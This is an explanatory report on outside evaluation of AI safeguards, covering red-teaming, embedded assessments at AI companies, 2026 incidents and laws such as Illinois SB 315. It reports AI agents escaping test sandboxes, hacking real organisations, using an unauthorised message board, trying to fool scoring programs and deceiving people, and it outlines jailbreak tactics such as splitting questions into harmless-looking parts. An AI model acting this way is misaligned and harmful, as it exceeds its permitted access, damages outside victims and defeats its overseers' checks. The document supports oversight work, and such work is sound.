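# Independent evaluation of AI safeguards and mitigations

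## Safeguards, mitigations and the people who test them

AI developers build safeguards into and around their models to prevent, detect or stop harmful use of a model, or harmful behaviour by the model itself. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes and a program that monitors an AI coding agent for attempts to switch off its own logging. Safeguards are one kind of mitigation, a term for any measure meant to reduce the risk from an AI system, including locks on the server room and rules about who may approve a release. The risk that remains with all mitigations in place is called the residual risk. A developer that releases a model has judged this risk acceptable. In an independent evaluation, people outside the company who have no stake in the result check the grounds for that judgement.

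### Capability and safeguard: an example

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone who is struggling to grow a dangerous virus. The evaluator writes 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions and gives them to a helpful-only model, a version of the chatbot that the developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The model answers 80 correctly.

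Next the evaluator takes the version that the public will use, with its refusal training and filters in place, and tries to get the same answers out of it by asking outright, by posing as a vaccine researcher, or by cutting a question into harmless-looking pieces. Four correct answers get through. That is a safeguard evaluation, and trying to defeat a safeguard under agreed rules in this way is known as red-teaming. (The numbers are invented.)

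If the evaluator had tested only the public version, the score of four would be hard to interpret. The safeguards might work, or the model might have so little knowledge of virology that there was nothing for them to block. The difference matters because a model with dangerous knowledge stays safe only until someone finds a better way around its safeguards than the evaluator did.

Real tests follow the same pattern. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes how outside organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested the company's models both with and without mitigations. For an evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) the final checkpoint (a version of a model saved at one point in its training) and a "railfree" version.

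### The kinds of mitigation

Misuse safeguards stop people from getting harmful help from a model. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute divides them into three types. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, apply to people who already have access to the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, deny access to people who would misuse it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective as people invent new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions. Developers combine safeguards because no single one withstands a determined attacker. For the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used trained refusals, real-time checks on the model's output, signals from users' accounts, different levels of access for different users, and monitoring.

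Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes these attempts and their limits. Filtering the training data removes useful science along with the harmful kind, since the same facts about pathogens serve vaccine work. A model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless sources, or a user may paste it into the conversation. "Unlearning", which tries to delete specific knowledge after training, may be reversible with a little further training on a small dataset. In mid-2025 developers relied more on measures applied after deployment.

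Internal-use safeguards address the damage that AI agents can do without any malicious user. Developers now use these agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, for their own research and coding. The usual safeguards are monitors that flag suspicious actions for review, limits on what an agent can access, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running it. These measures can fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing in 2026 and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes measures for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and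 protection against both misuse and misalignment once the public does.

Alignment training shapes what a model is inclined to do. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals, reward it for answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or train it to follow a written set of principles. The aim is for the model to decline harmful requests and to keep to acceptable goals when it works alone. Alignment training overlaps somewhat with misuse safeguards, since refusal training is alignment training applied to users' requests. The Frontier Model Forum considered it an open question whether these methods are reliable. They are also harder to test than a filter, because an evaluator can feed a filter thousands of inputs and count the misses, while a model's inclinations may appear only in situations that nobody thought to set up.

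The security of model weights protects everything else. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model on private hardware, with no filter, no monitor and no account to ban. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list the theft of weights among the risks that an outside audit should cover. Many safeguard evaluations leave it out, however. The AI Security Institute excludes measures against model theft from its principles, and the Frontier Model Forum excludes organisational security from its report. Anyone who commissions a "safeguard evaluation" and wants weight security in it should ask for it by name. (Some developers publish their weights, in which case there is nothing to steal, and filters or bans bind only those who use the developer's own service.)

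### The two stages of a safety framework

Most leading developers have a written safety framework that ties mitigations to capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical process that starts with a capability assessment, in which the developer checks whether the model crosses a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer carries out a mitigation assessment, which involves applying safeguards, testing how well they work, and deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable for further training or release. This order is meant to keep precautions proportionate to the danger, so that less capable models don't need the same safeguards as more capable ones.

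OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to two capability thresholds, "High" for a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for one that could open new routes. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, High capability in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, for a public release, misuse safeguards, while High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in self-improvement, and describes safeguards adapted to each model.

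The weak point is the link between the stages. If the capability tests underestimate what a model can do, the framework never requires anyone to check whether the safeguards work. The tests are also getting harder to interpret. AiNews reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged growing uncertainty in measuring capability thresholds when it revised its framework in early 2026.

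That revision also loosened the scheme. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy set capability levels, specified the mitigations for each, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), centres instead on risk reports, in which the company assesses the risks from its models and the measures against them, with provisions for external review. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The two stages remain the best way to understand what developers are trying to do, but because the policies change, an evaluator should check which version applies before testing anything against it.

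### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use the words "verification", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, and a buyer who does so in a contract can end up with the wrong service. Brundage and colleagues offer workable definitions. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers either or both.

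Suppose a developer states that a monitor reads every session of every internal agent. Verifying that claim means checking the logs for sessions the monitor didn't read. Evaluating the monitor means planting harmful actions in some sessions and counting how many it catches. A monitor that read every session but caught none of the planted actions would pass verification and fail evaluation.

An audit is more demanding. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then states how much assurance it can give that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For the most advanced AI developers, Brundage and colleagues reserve the term for outside work with deep access to non-public information. They wrote in January 2026 that auditing of these companies, in this sense, did not yet exist, although they counted METR's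 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of the lowest of their four assurance levels.

A developer's own staff know the system and can see nearly all of it, but they answer to a company that gains from a release. Outside testers are free of that pressure and approach problems differently, but they often lack the access needed to find less obvious flaws. They are also not always independent. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) includes cases in which a developer brings in outsiders to confirm its results or test them by other methods, and cases in which it mainly needs extra expertise or staff. An independent evaluator has to reach their own conclusions, while a specialist who runs tests designed by the developer may do valuable work without doing so.

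### The main evaluators

Six organisations come up repeatedly in this field, two of them government bodies.

- The UK AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests both the capabilities of models and their misuse safeguards, before and after release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit its work and that of the UK institute with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.
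- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own, and red-teams the systems that developers use to monitor agents internally.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, and in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control.
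- SecureBio tests biological capabilities, notably with its Virology Capabilities Test, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists among the tests in developers' own model reports.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as deception, manipulation and risks to children, and investigates incidents.

### From the outside interface to the inside of the company

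OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of unreleased models to GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In the years that followed, an evaluator usually received a checkpoint through an API, an interface for sending a model prompts and collecting its outputs, and rarely had more than a few weeks to test it before launch. Most tests measured capabilities. On the podcast episode AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder said that the case for current models' safety rested mostly on capability tests, and that tests of control or alignment might become the main basis later. The UK's AI Security Institute warned early on that an outside test could offer a snapshot of a system, but that the science was too young for it to certify the system as safe.

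Evaluators slowly gained deeper access to models. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, which may help an evaluator spot a model that is hiding its abilities. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, the company asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating its costly experiments, and changed some of those methods in response. But when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field around the start of 2026, most evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access, and assessments of mitigations were comparatively rare.

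Independent evaluation then began to move inside AI companies, largely because the risk had moved there too. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A model that can cause damage inside the company can do so months before any pre-release test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

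Charnock and colleagues identify a March 2026 exercise at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work within the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both exercises were small, but the one at Anthropic found flaws in a live safeguard that an evaluator working through an API would have had little chance of seeing.

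The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then publicly committed to hosting such assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, and many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

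## Why outside evaluation matters more as AI grows more capable

### From inability to reliance on safeguards

A developer can defend the release of a weak model without mentioning safeguards. The developer only has to show that the model can't cause serious harm, and capability evaluations are enough for that. For example, an agent that can't break into computers will do little damage if it tries.

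The argument that a model is safe because it can't do the harm fails once it can, and weakens even earlier, as evaluators run short of tasks hard enough to show that it can't. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. In June, METR (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not do so. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*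 (2026), published in November, catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent that harm. For example, it may claim that a filter will block dangerous requests, or that a monitor will catch a misbehaving agent and a sandbox will contain it. OpenAI has reached this point in cybersecurity. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems unless sufficient safeguards stop them. Wrongly concluding that a safeguard works can therefore lead to much more harm with these models than with earlier, less capable ones.

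### The same mistake at two levels of capability

A formula for expected harm shows how much more outside evaluation matters as AI grows more capable. Expected harm is the chance that the safeguards fail multiplied by the harm that follows if they do. In the table below, a developer estimates that chance at 1% when it is really 5%. The numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| | Harm if safeguards fail | Expected harm at 1% (the developer's estimate) | Expected harm at 5% (the true figure) | Harm the mistake hides |
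|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| More capable model | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The developer makes the same mistake in both rows, but the mistake hides a hundred times as much harm in the second. Suppose a review costs the equivalent of 1 unit and is certain to find the mistake, and the developer then reduces the chance of failure to the 1% it had assumed. The review would cost more than it saves for the less capable model, but it would save 40 units for the more capable one. Even a review with a one-in-ten chance of finding the mistake would save 4 units on average, well above its cost.

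The formula simplifies real cases, where safeguards can fail partly, nobody knows the chance of failure to within a percentage point, and a single figure for harm covers a wide range of outcomes. It also treats the chance of failure as independent of capability, so it underestimates the risk from capable agents, which are better at getting around containment. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its models escaped in July 2026.

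The chance of failure also depends heavily on which safeguards are switched on. After that escape, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a hacking exercise. In that test, the tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Those protections were not in place during the original exercise, so anyone who assumed they were could have misjudged the chance of failure by much more than the factor of five in the table.

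### Why the developer's own checks are not enough

The argument so far supports checking safeguards carefully, which a developer could do itself. There are three reasons to have outsiders check them as well.

Developers have a financial reason not to test their own models too hard, because a serious flaw is expensive to deal with and often delays other work. After the July incident, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity", according to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). It later paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company that expects such delays has a reason to test gently, or to stop testing once the results look good, and this can happen without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking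 their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They add that the public usually can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

An independent evaluator has no product launch at stake when a test goes badly, though one that depends on the developer for fees or access may have its own conflict of interest. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, independence also matters when choosing which risks to test. A developer can publish accurate results while leaving out the risks that are awkward for it.

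Staff also have blind spots, because people who build a system together tend to share assumptions about it. Anthropic ran hacking exercises in an environment that it believed, and told its models, had no internet connection. The environment was connected, and for months neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built it noticed. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. An outsider might not have thought of that either, but would be more likely to ask how anyone knows that the environment is offline, which the person who set it up might feel foolish asking. METR's March 2026 exercise at Anthropic found flaws that the company had missed, which is some direct evidence that outside evaluation helps.

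The last reason is that developers can't publish much of the evidence. The details of a monitor, including what it misses, would help the people or models trying to avoid it. Apollo Research proposes that an independent party review such material and report only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claim more credible without revealing those details.

For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty, but this is still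 better than relying on the judgement of the company that benefits.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Developers remove some safeguards for such tests to measure what the underlying model can do, and they rely on the test environment to contain it.

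OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking problems, on several models that were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. The models got around both restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model, never meant for release, did most of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

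Hugging Face was the first to make the intrusion public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. But in late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not understand what that behaviour meant, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs.

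OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It had not extended the safeguards on its public products to these evaluations, nor was it running its chain-of-thought monitors on them. Now that it knows what to look for, the company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

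Testing only OpenAI's released products would have revealed nothing about this gap. An evaluator with access to the company's internal practices could have found it by asking which evaluations the monitors covered, though it's uncertain whether anyone would have asked. For several days after OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders couldn't establish even basic facts. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

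The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had each gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's systems. They were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the environment, run by the outside testing company Irregular, was misconfigured and left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model obtained several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

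Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and watching the runs in real time would have helped. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, after closer analysis, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its audits before release had not found misalignment this severe.

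Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for a planned independent investigation by METR. This is modest evidence for outside review, because Anthropic found the transcripts as a result of having to prepare for METR, even though METR did not find them itself. On the other hand, Anthropic discovered the first three incidents and corrected its own explanation without waiting for an outsider's findings. Hiring an outside company is also no protection in itself, since the faulty environment was Irregular's. Anthropic had hired Irregular to build and help run capability tests, which is a different job from checking Anthropic's safeguards.

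Much less is public about Meta. According to Reuters (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had then hacked another company. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular notified Meta and maintained that the incident involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated cyber action. Meta had not named the victim, identified the systems involved or disclosed whether any data was exposed. In a letter to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's containment, real-time detection and rules for authorising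 weaker guardrails during tests.

Too few facts are available for anyone outside Meta and Irregular to tell how serious the failure was. This supports having a reviewer who can see the rest of the evidence, though it does not show that a reviewer would have prevented the break-in.

### Objections to outside evaluation

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, acknowledges that developers have far more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than third parties can feasibly build up. But it argues that some expertise, such as detecting scheming, has little to do with building products, and that an evaluator can develop it once and apply it at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if outside review becomes normal practice, because one cooperative developer can't sustain a specialist team.

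A reviewer does not need to know more than the developer to notice that a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, as METR did with the February risk report. The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment as a supplement to internal work, and considers it particularly valuable when a model is near a capability threshold or when the developer is introducing a new kind of mitigation. In both situations, the developer's own experience is a less reliable guide than usual. The objection that outsiders know less than the developer is strongest against short reviews with little access, where they may not learn enough to ask good questions.

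**Reviews take time.** UK AISI's early paper describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests that add manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. These delays are hard on a developer whose competitor is about to launch, and its staff must also set aside time to answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person at the company to reduce the burden.

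The delay from a review also has to be weighed against the harm from a failure. OpenAI's incident held up its research for weeks, but a review might not have prevented it, so it would be unfair to count all of that lost time in favor of reviews. The worked example suggests spending more time on review as the possible harm grows, so a light check may be enough for a weak model. UK AISI already does something like this, moving to a slower level of testing only when a quicker one gives worrying results.

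**Access creates security risks.** This objection has the most evidence of the four. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents happened in an outside company's test environments, and soon afterwards a government evaluator, UK AISI, disclosed its own. *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the developers' filters. It judged this trade-off acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute's investigation found no real-world harm from them.

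These cases show that running a capable model without its usual safeguards is dangerous, whoever does it. OpenAI's incident, for example, began on its own infrastructure. The sensible response is to contain the tests better. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Many reviews don't involve this danger, because an evaluator who reads logs and interviews staff doesn't need to run an agent.

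Outside evaluation can also expose company secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators working on a developer's premises will come across more sensitive information, sometimes by accident. They recommend vetting and supervising these evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take with them. Particularly sensitive systems may be safer to examine on the premises than remotely, because the developer can control the room and the equipment. Each extra person with access could still leak information, so the benefit of the review has to justify the remaining risk.

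**A favourable review may falsely reassure people.** METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Seven weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that the same model had broken into a real company's systems. METR had tested what the model could do, mostly in software research, and made no promise about how it would behave. But a customer or minister who heard only that an outside evaluator had examined the model could easily have taken this for general approval.

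A review can depend almost entirely on the developer's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Even a thorough review can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A model can also mislead the evaluator by recognising a test and behaving better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026) calls this problem evaluation awareness.

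Evaluators can partly address this by stating clearly what they did. Jurkovic and colleagues opened with the limits of their access, called their review "relatively lightweight" and disclosed Anthropic's veto, which the company did not use. Brundage and colleagues would go further and attach conditions to every finding, so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption stops being true. This won't help much if a company quotes the conclusion without the conditions. But without outside review, the public would have to rely on the developer, which has a stake in the answer and whose assurances can go out of date just as quickly.

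## What laws and company pledges require

Some rules require a developer to let outsiders test its models or safeguards. Others require an audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Still others require only that it disclose how it uses outsiders. An evaluation that satisfies one kind of rule may not satisfy another, so anyone planning one should find out early which rules apply. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

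| Instrument | Applies to | What outsiders must do | Start | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, with two exceptions | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Enforcement under the EU's AI Act, including fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Audit compliance every year | January 2028 for the audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
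| California SB 53 | The same group | Nothing, but the developer discloses how it uses them | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same group | Nothing, but the developer discloses how it uses them | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Assess whether internal controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty |

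### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which offers a way to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance by other appropriate methods.

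Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory is exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance is already established, or that it could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

The "similarly safe" exception spares a developer from repeating a full outside evaluation for every small update. But it rests partly on comparable benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores may differ in how readily they try to break out of a sandbox. The think tank interface recommended a stricter rule that would require outside assessment by default and exempt a developer only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

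The duty applies to "model evaluations", a phrase people often use to mean capability tests, so a client who also wants the evaluator to attack the filters should put that in the contract. The contract should also state what the evaluator will have access to. Researchers have proposed specific levels of access for the Code.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model, have a model recalled, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching the Act, so a company can't avoid them by declining to sign the Code.

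### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois's frontier AI law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three state laws place their main duties on "large frontier developers". In Illinois, that means a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

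These laws deal with catastrophic risk. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Evaluating safeguards against small-scale fraud or self-harm therefore won't help a company comply, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

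**Disclosure.** Under SB 315, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations, and the risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When it releases a new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer that used no outside evaluators for a model could comply by saying so, unless its framework had promised to use them.

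California has had the same kind of disclosure duty since 1 January 2026. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois has a matching provision. These provisions are among the few legal duties that apply to models before release, the stage at which the incidents of July 2026 began. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and Illinois exempts the summaries from freedom of information requests. An outside evaluator will see them only if the developer or the state agrees.

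Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring yearly third-party audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as part of SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

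A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An ordinary accounting firm would therefore need to bring in specialists.

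The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to review these materials at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted version, so officials may not see the evidence behind a disputed finding.

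Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies with revenue in the billions, which may worry more about a published finding of non-compliance.

### How a company can pass an audit with weak safeguards

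The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, which leaves the developer to set its own standard for safeguards. The NYU centre says the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards".

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, staff will run 500 known jailbreaks against the filter that blocks questions on biological weapons. The filter must stop at least 95% of them, and a named executive must then approve the release. The auditor inspects the records and finds that the developer complied, because staff ran all 500 jailbreaks, the filter stopped 490 (98%), and the executive signed.

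An evaluator then spends three days attacking the same filter with methods that aren't on the list. She splits each dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, asks them in separate conversations and combines the answers. She gets usable answers to 70 of 100 questions. (All the numbers are invented.) The auditor made no mistake, because the developer promised in its framework only that the filter would stop old attacks. If the developer had told the public that the filter stops nearly all attempts, it might have broken the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

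Conversely, a developer with an excellent filter would fail a compliance audit if the executive forgot to sign. These audits are still useful, because a safeguard doesn't protect anyone if staff stop applying it, and an evaluator who tests a model for three days in March can't tell whether staff followed the procedure in October. But a minister or customer who wants to know whether the filter works needs someone to test it by trying to get past it.

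A developer could combine both kinds of check by promising in its framework to have outsiders red-team the filter before each major release, and to withhold the model if they get past the filter more than a stated number of times. The yearly audit would then cover whether the test took place and whether the developer abided by the result.

### Company frameworks and the September pledges

Few developers have promised anything so specific. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading companies agreed to consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and their own frameworks use similar wording. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, provides for outsiders to stress-test safeguards if a deployment warrants it and high-quality testing is available. OpenAI decides whether both conditions hold, so it could launch a model with no outside test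 of its safeguards and still comply with its policy.

Developers have some legitimate reasons for this wording. A small update may not need weeks of red-teaming, and a qualified evaluator may not be available. State laws also encourage vagueness, because California and Illinois can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A pledge to "involve third parties as appropriate" is much harder to break than one to "commission outside red-teaming before every major release". It also gives an auditor little to check beyond how often the company found outside involvement appropriate.

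In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded assessments, with employee-level access in OpenAI's case. These pledges go further than anything in the three state laws because they bring outsiders close to the systems that failed in July. However, they bind only those two companies, and no regulator supervises them. Whether the companies kept their pledges depends largely on the access they then granted. If a company wrote its pledge into its published framework, breaking it could lead to a fine, so anyone negotiating an embedded assessment could reasonably ask the company to do this.

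### The White House Accord

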